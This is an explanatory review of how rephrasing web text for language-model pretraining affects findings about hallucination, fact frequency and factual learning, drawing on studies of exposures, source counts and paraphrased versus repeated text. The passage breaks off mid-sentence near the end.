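# Testing hallucination findings with paired open pretraining runs on web text and rephrased text

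## What is rephrased pretraining text, and why might it change findings about hallucination?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In this stage, software adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large collection of documents. Developers measure training text in tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion of them. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but hasn't been tuned to follow instructions.

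A hallucination is a fluent statement of fact by a model that is false or has no basis in its training text. For example, a model might give the wrong birth year for a minor poet in the same tone as the right one for Shakespeare. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct, so it can still be wrong often.

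Until recently, most pretraining text was web text as people had written it. Many newer models also train on rephrased text, which a language model (the generator) produces by rewriting an existing document (the source document). Much of what researchers know about hallucination comes from models trained on ordinary web text. Whether it carries over to models trained on rephrased text depends on what rephrasing does to individual facts.

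### One paragraph in three styles

Here is an invented post from a village blog:

> so the old ferry house at Harl Point finally has its new roof!! grandad always said a Dane called Niels Torvald built it in 1874 and rowed people over till the bridge opened in 1911. cafe open saturdays, dogs welcome

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompts that the chip maker NVIDIA used to rewrite a large body of web pages. The table shows the post rewritten according to three of those prompts. The rewrites are also invented.

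| Style | Instruction to the generator, shortened | A plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passage | Paraphrase the text in the high-quality English of Wikipedia | Niels Torvald, a Danish boatman, built the ferry house at Harl Point in 1874 and operated the crossing until a bridge opened in 1911. The building recently received a new roof. |
| Question-and-answer pairs | Ask up to eight questions of various forms about facts in the text, and answer them | Who built the ferry house at Harl Point? Niels Torvald. Did the bridge open before or after 1900? After 1900, in 1911. |
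| Knowledge list | Extract the facts, details and numbers as an organised list | Ferry house at Harl Point: builder Niels Torvald (Danish), year 1874. Ferry service: ended when the bridge opened, 1911. |

All three rewrites are easier to read than the post, but they all leave out the grandfather, so the blogger's family story now reads as fact.

Rephrasing starts from a given document, unlike synthetic text that has no source. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used both in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They gave the generator a web page to rewrite for rephrased text, but only keywords and instructions to write a chapter for synthetic textbooks, so the facts in the chapter had to come from the generator's own parameters. Su and colleagues also stress that rephrasing does not use the generator as a "knowledge bank", and add that a fairly light model can therefore do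 the rephrasing. The Korean company SKT uses both methods, making part of its synthetic data from a seed corpus and part by synthesising knowledge from topics, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

This difference matters a lot for studying hallucination, because anyone who has the source document can check a rephrased statement against it. A textbook chapter written from keywords has no source document, so its claims have to be checked against other evidence. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft's developers, who trained their Phi models heavily on textbook-style text, have acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination.

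### Who trains on rephrased text, and how much of it

The practice goes back to *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), by Maini, Seto and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University. They called their method WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). Good web text was running short, and repeating the same text more than about four times brought little gain, so they had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite passages from the public web corpus C4. They rephrased about 85 billion tokens of web text and mixed the rewrites with the originals one to one. Models with 1.3 billion parameters then reached the same quality with about a third of the computation.

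NVIDIA applied the method at a larger scale within the year. The best open web corpora of the time got their quality from filters that discarded about 90% of the text, which left too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. In response, Su and colleagues built a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of training. Among developers' own reports, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest figure, more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rephrased web text. The rephrasing builds on *BeyondWeb*, an earlier framework from the data firm DatologyAI, which contributed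 to the project. The team drew 17 trillion tokens for training from a 20-trillion-token mix. If all the rephrased web text went into that mix, it made up about a third of it. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, lists MiniMax, NVIDIA and the Kimi team at Moonshot AI among the other developers whose recent releases rely on some form of rephrasing.

Developers also train on text that other developers rephrased. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens for *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's open Nemotron collection, including two later versions of Nemotron-CC. Not all of that 70% is rephrased, because the collection also includes code, mathematics and legal text. Sharing rephrased text means that one generator's patterns and mistakes can end up in models from companies that never ran it.

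Closed developers rarely disclose how much of their training text is synthetic, let alone rephrased. *It's All Training* states that many frontier laboratories build such datasets internally and that none are public. Outsiders therefore do not know how much any effect of rephrased text on hallucination matters for the most widely used models.

### Four changes to a fact's record

Rephrasing can make a fact appear more often in the corpus, vary its wording, drop or distort it, or add knowledge from the model that does the rephrasing.

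An exposure is one occurrence in training of a passage that states a given fact. The source count is the number of independent documents that state it, not counting rephrased copies. Exposures already outnumber sources in web text, since Su and colleagues report that popular filtered corpora contain around 80% near-duplicates, but rephrasing makes the gap much larger. NVIDIA ran its best documents through five prompts and turned 451 billion source tokens into roughly 1.5 trillion synthetic ones. It also appended the question-and-answer pairs to the passage they came from, so a single training document could state a fact twice. If the ferry-house post had counted as high quality, Torvald's name might have had six or more exposures from a source count of one.

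The multiplication is also uneven. Low-quality documents went through one prompt, and medium-quality documents went through none, for lack of time and resources. Rephrasing therefore changes how common facts are relative to one another, and a researcher cannot undo this change by dividing every count by the same number. In the corpus behind *It's All Training*, the pipeline expanded every chosen Wikipedia passage a hundredfold but did not expand facts outside the chosen articles.

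The extra exposures differ in wording, unlike near-duplicates on the web. Maini and colleagues measured the original web text at a US school reading level of grade 7 to 8, the encyclopedia style at grade 10 and the question-and-answer style at grade 6. A fact that a blogger stated once now appears in a long formal sentence and again as the short answer to a direct question, which is close to how users and benchmarks later ask for it. Across the whole corpus, rephrasing could instead make the wording less varied, because a single generator writes everything in a few styles. Maini and colleagues list the diversity of the output as a limitation and leave measuring it to others.

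Rephrasing can also drop or distort facts. Maini and colleagues capped passages at 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information, and Su and colleagues cut documents into segments for much the same reason. Some loss is deliberate. One of NVIDIA's prompts instructs the generator to disregard content without useful facts, which would remove the café's opening hours. Distortions are harder to spot. In one sample rewrite printed by Maini and colleagues, a survey that stores answers "anonymously" becomes one that keeps them "confidential", which means something different. Another sample, made from a jumbled page about a car, contains a question about the car's problems whose answer begins with a count of 4,850,420, a stray number from a sales listing. When NVIDIA's corpus was released, nobody had established how common such errors were in it. Su and colleagues say that they did not verify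 the rewrites' factual accuracy or their fidelity to the originals.

In the samples, the generator sometimes adds its own knowledge, which the definition of rephrasing seems to exclude. The car page breaks off mid-sentence, with a rating of 8.4 "by The." The encyclopedia rewrite completes the name as The Car Connection, while the question-and-answer rewrite leaves the fragment unchanged. A turkey-burger recipe stops before the cooking begins, and a rewrite adds cooking times of five minutes a side, then two or three under the broiler. Both additions may well be right, but neither has any basis in the source document, and a model trained on the rewrite cannot distinguish them from the rest of the text.

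Maini and colleagues tested for this kind of leakage by comparing sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, for original and rewritten passages in a sample of 1,000. They found the embeddings highly similar and concluded that the rewrites added no information. But this measure is too coarse to detect small additions, because inserting one name or number hardly changes the similarity score. In the same paper, they suggest that the generator may correct popular misconceptions as it rewrites, which would be a welcome addition of knowledge. Some prompts explicitly call for new text, such as the "Continue" prompt, one of those that Niklaus and colleagues compare. It has the generator extend a text in its existing style, and any new fact in the extension has a source count of zero.

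These changes can have opposing effects on hallucination. More exposures and more wordings should make a true fact easier to learn, but they do the same for a false one, and a mistake in the source document can spread to every rewrite. If an error appears in only one rewrite, the model trains on statements that contradict each other. When the rewrites drop a hedge, as in the grandfather example, the model trains on confident statements of something the original writer was unsure about.

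### The findings at stake, and why they need paired runs

Frequency findings relate how often the pretraining text states a fact to how likely the model is to get it right. Acquisition findings describe how a model learns and forgets a fact during training, including whether it learns better from varied statements of the fact than from identical repeats. Calibration findings link a well-calibrated base model's hallucination rate to the share of monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

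All of these depend on counts or wordings that rephrasing changes. Torvald's ferry house is a monofact in the web corpus. After six differently worded exposures, it is no longer one by a literal count, although all six come from a single blogger's claim. An experiment is needed to determine whether the fact then behaves like a rare one or a common one.

Comparing the error counts of two finished models, one trained on much rephrased text and the other on little, would show almost nothing about the effect of rephrasing. Two developers' models also differ in size, architecture, tokenizer, length of training, choice of documents and later tuning, and any of these could account for a gap. Tuning is especially troublesome because it affects abstention, where a model declines to answer or says it does not know. A model that abstains more makes fewer false statements even if it has learned no more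 facts. In *It's All Training*, for example, the pipeline behind the corpus aimed a fifth of the queries at a refusal, a correction or a hedge, and the paper attributes part of its models' advantage in factual precision to their declining to make things up. Outsiders also cannot count exposures in a closed model's corpus, because they cannot read it.

Paired runs avoid most of this. They share architecture, token budget (the total number of tokens a model trains on) and settings, and differ only in the text under test. Niklaus and colleagues used this approach to study a different question. They trained a series of models with the same 1.2-billion-parameter architecture, each for 10,000 steps and about 21 billion tokens, so they could vary the prompt while keeping everything else fixed. Kang and colleagues complain that before such studies, each group used its own set-up and the results were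 hard to compare.

Matching the training settings is not enough, though. *It's All Training* also trained two models identical to its 600-million-parameter one except for the pretraining data, one on English Wikipedia and the other on a collection of educational PDFs. The synthetic corpus was generated from about 58,000 selected articles, so the training texts differed in facts as well as wording. Isolating the effect of rephrasing requires both runs in a pair to start from the same source documents. The runs also need to be repeated with new training seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, because two runs on identical text already differ a little by chance. A result from one pair holds for the generator and prompts that produced its rephrased text, but may not hold for others, because rephrasing methods vary too much to count as a single treatment.

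Even with a clean pair of runs, nobody can say exactly how many pages mention a given natural fact, or whether that fact was already in the generator's training data. Planted facts, which experimenters invent and insert into the training text at known frequencies, remove this doubt because a model can't have learned them anywhere else.

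## Does a fact's frequency still predict whether a model knows it?

Models trained on web text are still more likely to answer a question about a fact correctly when more documents mention that fact, and research on open corpora in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed this pattern. Rephrasing complicates the pattern because it separates three quantities that usually rise together in web text: how often the corpus states a fact, how many independent documents state it, and how large a share of the training text it takes up.

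### Counting documents

The best-known result comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. To find how many training documents supported the answer to a quiz question, they ran an entity linker (software that matches names in text to entries in a database) over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

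A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read one of the documents they had counted for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Their counts are therefore noisy, because most of the documents they counted do not state the fact in full.

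The relationship was still strong. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. The number of documents that mention Dante, or the number that mention Florence, predicted accuracy less well. Among pairs that appeared together fewer than five times, these simpler counts no longer correlated with accuracy.

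Kandpal and colleagues showed that human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do worse on rare facts simply because the questions are harder. This check is only partial, because the annotators could read the background text while the models had to answer from memory.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people discuss a subject, because counting documents takes a lot of computation and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, many about obscure subjects. The correlation between page views and correct answers ranged from about 0.1 for a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, to about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions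 about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo 6B scored 15% and GPT-3 scored 19%. Popularity hardly affected accuracy on questions about countries, probably because a model can often guess the country from a name.

Page views measure what people read on Wikipedia, so they stay the same however many times a developer rephrases a page for training. A researcher who sorts PopQA by page views can see which facts a model knows, but not whether extra copies of a fact helped the model learn it.

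### Newer evidence from open corpora

Newer models show the same pattern. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) made the most careful counts in *LMEnt*. They trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and annotated every mention of every entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". PopQA accuracy tracked the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked page views. As in the earlier work, larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages but barely better on rarer ones.

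Several other groups have found the same relationship in different models:

- *Beyond Scaling* (2025) reports that joint mentions explain about 75% of the variation in a 7-billion-parameter model's recall. That figure comes from averages over groups of facts, which makes the fit look tighter than it would for single facts.
- *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a fully open model, through training. The correlation appeared early, grew stronger over time and held across languages.
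- *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looked inside OLMo and GPT-J at whether a single linear operation could take the model from a subject to its answer. How well this worked correlated at 0.82 with joint mentions of subject and answer, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject alone.

The broadest recent test asked models for scholarly references, which they often invent. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten references on each of 24 topics, then checked nearly 9,000 of them against bibliographic databases. For 16 models of known size, they fitted

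quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. On a simpler linear fit, ten times as many works on a topic went with about 0.08 more quality. Like page views, S is a proxy, since nobody counted the works in the models' training data.

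Frequency doesn't fully predict whether a model knows a fact. During training, Gottesman and colleagues' largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 joint mentions and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. Among frequent facts, those it got right tended to come from passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or description, so one mention of a fact can help a model more than another.

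### Correlation and cause

All of these results are correlations, and common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Writers state common facts in more ways, surround them with more related facts and perhaps put them on better-edited pages. Any of these differences could help a model learn them.

Kandpal and colleagues tested for a causal link by removing documents. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had done badly on those too. This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the experiment cut each count to zero, so it doesn't show how much each additional document helps. The second model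 also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall.

Comparing models trained on different web corpora would not help much either, because largely the same facts are common in each. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between facts' document counts in four of these corpora.

Researchers have more control when they plant the facts themselves. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed hundreds of thousands of invented biographies into web text. Each short biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% or less of the text, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%.

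Longer training did not make up for a small share of biographies in the mix. A 70-million-parameter model trained with biographies at 20% of the mix still scored near zero after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model also stayed near zero after about 200 exposures. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a small model reduces its prediction error most by using its parameters for general web text until the biographies are frequent enough to be worth storing. Hubble, an open suite of models, shows a similar dilution when the surrounding corpus grows.

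This is the best evidence that a fact's relative frequency (its exposures divided by the total training tokens) can matter separately from its number of exposures. But the conditions were extreme. No natural set of similar facts fills a fifth of a corpus, and the sharpest results come from very small models. Gu and colleagues also found that the threshold falls as models grow, so a large model might learn the same facts when they make up a much smaller share of the corpus.

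### How rephrasing splits "frequency"

Suppose three documents state a fact once each, and a developer has each one rephrased four times and keeps the originals. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of retaining the fact, the expected number of exposures is

3 + 3 × 4 × 0.9 = 13.8

The source count is still 3, because no new writer has written about the fact. In a web corpus, another document usually adds both an exposure and a source, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that some near-duplicates survive even careful deduplication. The document counts in the older studies therefore measured something between exposures and sources.

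The effect on relative frequency depends on the rest of the corpus. If the developer rephrases every document four times at about its original length, the corpus grows fivefold. If the token budget also grows fivefold, the fact's exposures rise only 4.6-fold because some rewrites drop the fact, so its relative frequency falls to 92% of what it was. If the token budget stays at its original size, training covers only a fifth of the enlarged corpus and includes the fact about 2.8 times, slightly less often than before.

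Selective rephrasing, as in NVIDIA's pipeline, has a much larger effect. If a similar pipeline doubles the size of a corpus and the model trains on all of it, a fact in three documents chosen for rephrasing goes from 3 exposures to 13.8, and its relative frequency rises 2.3-fold. A fact that was equally common on the web, but appeared in three documents the pipeline skipped, still has 3 exposures, and its relative frequency halves.

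Nothing in the training text tells the model which passages share a source, so any effect of source count would have to come from the content. Three people writing independently about the Harl Point ferry would mention Torvald with different details, whereas four rewrites of one blog post all mention him with the same ferry house and bridge. Independent writers also make different mistakes, so if one gets the year wrong, the other two may contradict it. Varied wording may have its own effect, because *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which recall required varied statements of a fact and repeating one template was not enough.

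### How many rare facts disappear

The example assumes 90%, which the one available measurement suggests is too high. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted individual facts from Wikipedia articles and had a language model judge whether the rewrites of each article still stated them. Taken together, the rewrites in the four WRAP styles preserved 73% of the facts, and those from NVIDIA's five prompts preserved 77%. In articles with 100 or more facts, the figures fell to 61% and 67%. The rewrites often omitted minor people and places, table rows and exact dates.

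These figures pool all the rewrites of an article, so a fact counts as surviving if any rewrite states it. The average WRAP rewrite therefore retains at most 73% of the facts. If the four rewrites dropped facts independently, each would retain about 28%. With retention between those two values, the fact in the example would have between 6 and 12 exposures instead of 13.8.

The measurement deserves some caution because Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method that rewrites one fact at a time. Their judge was also strict, counting a full date shortened to a year as a loss. For both WRAP and NVIDIA's prompts, their results for prose-only articles match those for all articles to the decimal, which is odd and worth checking. However, the judge agreed with a human review in 96 of 100 cases.

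They did not sort facts by how common they are across a corpus, so the loss of rare facts remains unmeasured. Rare facts are probably lost more often than average, since a minor person in a long article is less likely to appear elsewhere than the article's main subject. An omitted fact still has its original exposures if the developer keeps the original documents in the training data, but if the developer trains only on the rewrites, the training data will lack any fact that comes from a single article and is omitted from every rewrite.

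Filtering removes text before any rephrasing begins. The published figures measure how much text is removed, not how many facts are lost. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the widely used DCLM-Baseline recipe retains 2.1% of its original pool. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a model-based filter that removed a further 24.8% of documents after simpler rules had run. Its removal rate for reference pages was well above the average.

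A calculation shows why such losses fall mainly on rare facts. If a filter kept a random 2.1% of documents, a fact stated in 100 of the original documents would have an 88% chance of surviving in at least one, and a fact stated in three would have a 6% chance. Real filters don't choose at random, and much of what they delete is duplicate text, so these numbers only illustrate the imbalance. No published study appears to have counted how many rare facts filtering removes.

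Repeating some facts more often may not make up for leaving others out. Wang and colleagues trained one model on questions and answers about all their extracted facts and another on questions about half of them, with the same token budget. The second model had more training on each fact it covered, but it scored 24.8% on PopQA, against 27.0% for the first. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, however, randomly discarding some biographies increased the total number that models memorised. Those models had been learning almost nothing from the full set, and discarding some biographies let the rest appear often enough to be memorised. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, which presumably had the capacity to learn more facts.

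### Three rival predictions

A model's accuracy on a fact could depend on the fact's exposure count, source count or relative frequency. The table shows how planting facts could distinguish between these possibilities, starting with a fact that appears in three web documents. It assumes 90% retention and that rewrites are the same length as the originals.

| Training text | Exposures | Source count | Relative frequency (web text = 1) |
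|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Every document rephrased four times, token budget five times larger | 13.8 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Only the fact's three documents rephrased four times, same token budget | 13.8 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Eleven more independent documents about the fact, same token budget | 14 | 14 | 4.7 |

If accuracy on a fact depends on how many times the model sees it, then rephrasing every document, rephrasing only the fact's own documents, and adding independent documents that state the fact should all raise accuracy above the web-text condition by about the same amount. If accuracy depends on the fact's relative frequency, rephrasing every document should bring no gain, but the other two changes should help equally. If it depends on the number of independent sources, only adding independent documents should help. More than one of these explanations may be partly right. Rephrasing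 every document also requires a much longer training run, which improves a model in general, so that condition needs its own control.

The differences may be modest. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as the number of relevant documents grew a thousandfold, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. If rephrased copies raised accuracy as much as independent documents do, and the same rate held for very rare facts, going from 3 to 13.8 exposures would add about 7 points.

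The evidence so far favours relative frequency in small models, but nobody appears to have varied the number of sources while holding the number of exposures fixed. The same gap affects findings about monofacts.

In the closest existing result for rephrased text, Wang and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 20 billion tokens of WRAP-style rewrites of Wikipedia. The model's accuracy on PopQA rose from 12% to 15% for questions about subjects with 100 to 1,000 monthly page views and fell from 51% to 49% for those about subjects with more than 10,000. Popularity still predicted accuracy, except that the model did better on subjects with fewer than 100 views than on those with 100 to 1,000. Wang and colleagues give no such breakdown for a model trained on the original articles, so the gain on obscure subjects may come from more training on Wikipedia in any form. We also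 cannot tell from their results which of the three predictions is right, because they sorted the questions by page views.

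## Does a reworded statement teach a fact better than a repeated one?

A count of exposures gives four rewrites of a blog post the same weight as four exact copies, but rewording may change how much each exposure teaches. Experiments with invented facts suggest that varied wording strongly affects whether a model can use a fact to answer a new question. In the tests closest to ordinary pretraining, however, plain paraphrases have taught facts about as well as exact repeats.

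### How a fact rises and fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked a model's knowledge of individual facts during pretraining. They resumed the training of OLMo from three saved checkpoints, using its original data, and inserted passages that GPT-4 had invented, such as a history of the fortieth government of Mars. The model trained on 40 passages ten times each in identical wording, on another 40 ten times each in varied wording, and on a final 40 once. The repeats came 100 training steps apart, with a new batch of text at each step, and ordinary training continued for 1,500 steps after the last repeat.

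Chang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct final phrase of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. After each exposure to a passage, the correct phrase quickly became more probable, then gradually less so as the model trained on other text. A model learns a fact when these small gains accumulate faster than they fade.

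To measure the fading, they calculated how much of the gain remained *t* steps after its peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the correct phrase's probability, ℓ₀ is its value before the first exposure, and ℓ_peak is its highest value shortly after the last exposure. R fell by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in *t*. The drop was 0.25 for repeated passages at the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, tested with paraphrased sentences. On the fitted line, about 59% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 34% after 1,000 and 9% after 10,000.

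Identical repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but those gains usually faded faster, and the two versions ended at a similar level. The gains from paraphrases no longer faded more slowly when Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences of text to 128. The two versions also used different passages, so some of the difference may have come from the passages.

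Chang and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate how long a gain would take to disappear. At the middle checkpoint, with paraphrased test sentences, it would take about 95 billion tokens for repeated passages and 87 billion for reworded ones. They infer that a model will never learn a fact whose exposures are further apart than this, however long training lasts. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, six evenly spaced exposures to Torvald's ferry house would be 2.5 trillion tokens apart, and keeping the gaps below the threshold would take more than 150 exposures. The threshold is a rough guide, because the fitted lines cover 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and the estimate extends them some fifteen times further. Chang and colleagues also expect the threshold to vary with how many related facts the corpus contains.

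### When confident errors begin

Chang and colleagues started from models that had already trained on at least 168 billion tokens, whereas Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed models from the start of training. Their standard model had just 44 million parameters and trained only on short biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer.

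The model first learned how common each answer was overall. With 200 equally likely universities, the best it could do at this stage was give each a probability of 0.5%. Its predictions then stopped improving for a long time before it began to connect particular people with their attributes. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest as one explanation that the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person.

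During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to a person's name when predicting an attribute. To test how much these attention patterns mattered, Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

The model began to hallucinate when it started to learn facts about the people in its training data. It gave confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the data, although the best answer was still to assign every university a probability of 0.5%. The biographies contained no errors for the model to copy, so these hallucinations came from learning to recall facts. The model was less confident about people who weren't in the data than about those who were, so its probabilities still carried some information about which people it had learned about.

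The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data much more often than others. The model began to learn individual facts sooner, but it could overfit, which means fitting the training text so closely that it does worse on other text. Selective rephrasing also makes some facts much more common than others, so it might have a similar effect. But Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that a large model trained on varied text has a comparable plateau.

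### Storing a fact and retrieving it

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. In the best-known demonstration, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then fine-tuned them to answer questions. The models answered 9.7% of test questions correctly when each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, and 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences.

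The models in the first group had learned the text. According to the abstract of a 2023 MBZUAI talk on this work, *Physics of Language Models*, a model can predict its training biographies perfectly and still be impossible to fine-tune to answer simple questions, such as when someone was born. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can reliably extract a fact only if the training text presents it in varied ways.

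The likely reason is that in a fixed text, the employer always comes after the same birthplace and university, so the model can predict it from those words without connecting it to the person's name. A question contains the name but none of those other words, so this shortcut fails. Shuffling the sentences forces the model to rely on the name. Zucchet and colleagues found that shuffling was crucial, while the wording of the sentences needed only some variety. This suggests that reorganising a document, for example into a list or a set of questions, may help retrieval more than paraphrasing it sentence by sentence.

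A similar split appears in web search. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models that learn to produce the right page for a search query. After 16 exposures to each query and its page, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 67% of the queries in its training data, slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter model after two exposures. Repeating the same queries did not improve results on new queries about the same pages, but spreading the exposures over different queries did.

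Varying the wording isn't always enough to teach a fact. Gu and colleagues reworded and reshuffled their biographies each time they appeared in training, but small models still failed to learn them when the biographies made up less than a threshold share of the training mix.

A reworded statement can also be too different from the original to help. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) planted 2,048 invented facts in the training text of English–Arabic models, always in paraphrased documents. When the models answered questions in one language, an exposure to the fact in the other language counted only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the same language. Transfer failed even between two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens. A translated copy of a fact therefore adds to its exposure count but may barely help a model answer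 questions in the original language.

### Repeats, paraphrases and auxiliary views

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) compared repeats and paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, which explain the same content in a different form. Their auxiliary views were blog posts, textbook chapters, and Stack Exchange-style questions and answers.

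Lee and colleagues started from existing OLMo-2 base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters rather than training from scratch. In the main experiments, they continued training these models for 100 steps. The new material came from 36 real documents more recent than OLMo-2's training data: computer science papers, opinions of US appeals courts and medical case reports. Every batch combined this material, in one form or another, with general web text. All conditions had the same number of tokens about the documents. They then tested the models with 6,435 statements about facts in the documents and 430 that required an inference.

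Experiments with six of the documents tested paraphrasing at smaller batch sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter model and batches of 64 sequences, repeating the original text improved the model's performance on the inference tests for about 20 exposures. Performance then levelled off and fell sharply as the model overfitted. When training cycled through the original and nine paraphrases, the model kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrasing helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model.

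The advantage of paraphrasing shrank as the batches grew. With 256 sequences per batch, repeated text no longer led to a collapse, and the inference results were nearly as good as with paraphrases. On stated facts, paraphrasing helped with small batches but did worse than repetition at 256 sequences in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Lee and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing helps less with large batches because the additional general text also prevents overfitting.

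So the documents' share of the training text changed along with the batch size. If the six documents were of average length, they made up about 13% of a batch of 64 sequences and 3% of a batch of 256. The experiment can't show whether the benefit depended on the batch size or on that share.

Another study supports the idea that paraphrases work partly by preventing overfitting. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on documents about fictitious companies. With identical repeats, the model started to overfit after about seven passes. Hiding randomly chosen tokens on each pass raised accuracy to 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for training on nine times as much text, produced by paraphrasing. Hiding tokens doesn't restate any fact in new words, so it probably helps by keeping the model from fitting the exact text. Combining the two methods gave the highest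 accuracy, so the paraphrases must also have contributed something else.

Auxiliary views still helped when batches were larger. In the test closest to real pretraining, Lee and colleagues resumed training OLMo-2 7B from a late checkpoint. They used the original data and learning-rate schedule, with batches of 1,024 sequences, and added the new material for 100 steps. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

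| Added text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The differences between repeats and paraphrases are too small to mean much, especially since Lee and colleagues list only one default training seed. The benefit of the auxiliary views was clearer but depended on the test. The model trained only on auxiliary views was best at choosing the right answer, but it gave the exact missing phrase a lower probability than the model trained on repeated originals did. Its training data included that phrase less often, because the views contained only 33% of the exact phrases needed for the tests of stated facts, compared with 70% in the originals.

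A stronger generator did not produce more useful views. Lee and colleagues tried eleven generator configurations, and accuracy on stated facts stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. Accuracy was not clearly related to how much the generator knew about the subjects, so the views probably did not work mainly by passing on that knowledge. Accuracy tended to rise with the amount of text the generator wrote. The original set of views contained almost eight times as many tokens as the documents, which left a lot of room to explain facts as well as restate them. A test with views written by people gave similar results but covered only two documents.

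### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies disagree about how much paraphrasing helps factual learning. Allen-Zhu and Li found a large benefit. Chang and colleagues found little or none, as their repeated and paraphrased passages ended at a similar level. Lee and colleagues argue that batch size explains the conflict, since Allen-Zhu and Li used small batches and Chang and colleagues used large ones. However, they overstate the conflict by reading Chang and colleagues as finding that paraphrasing made factual learning worse.

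The studies also differ in several other ways:

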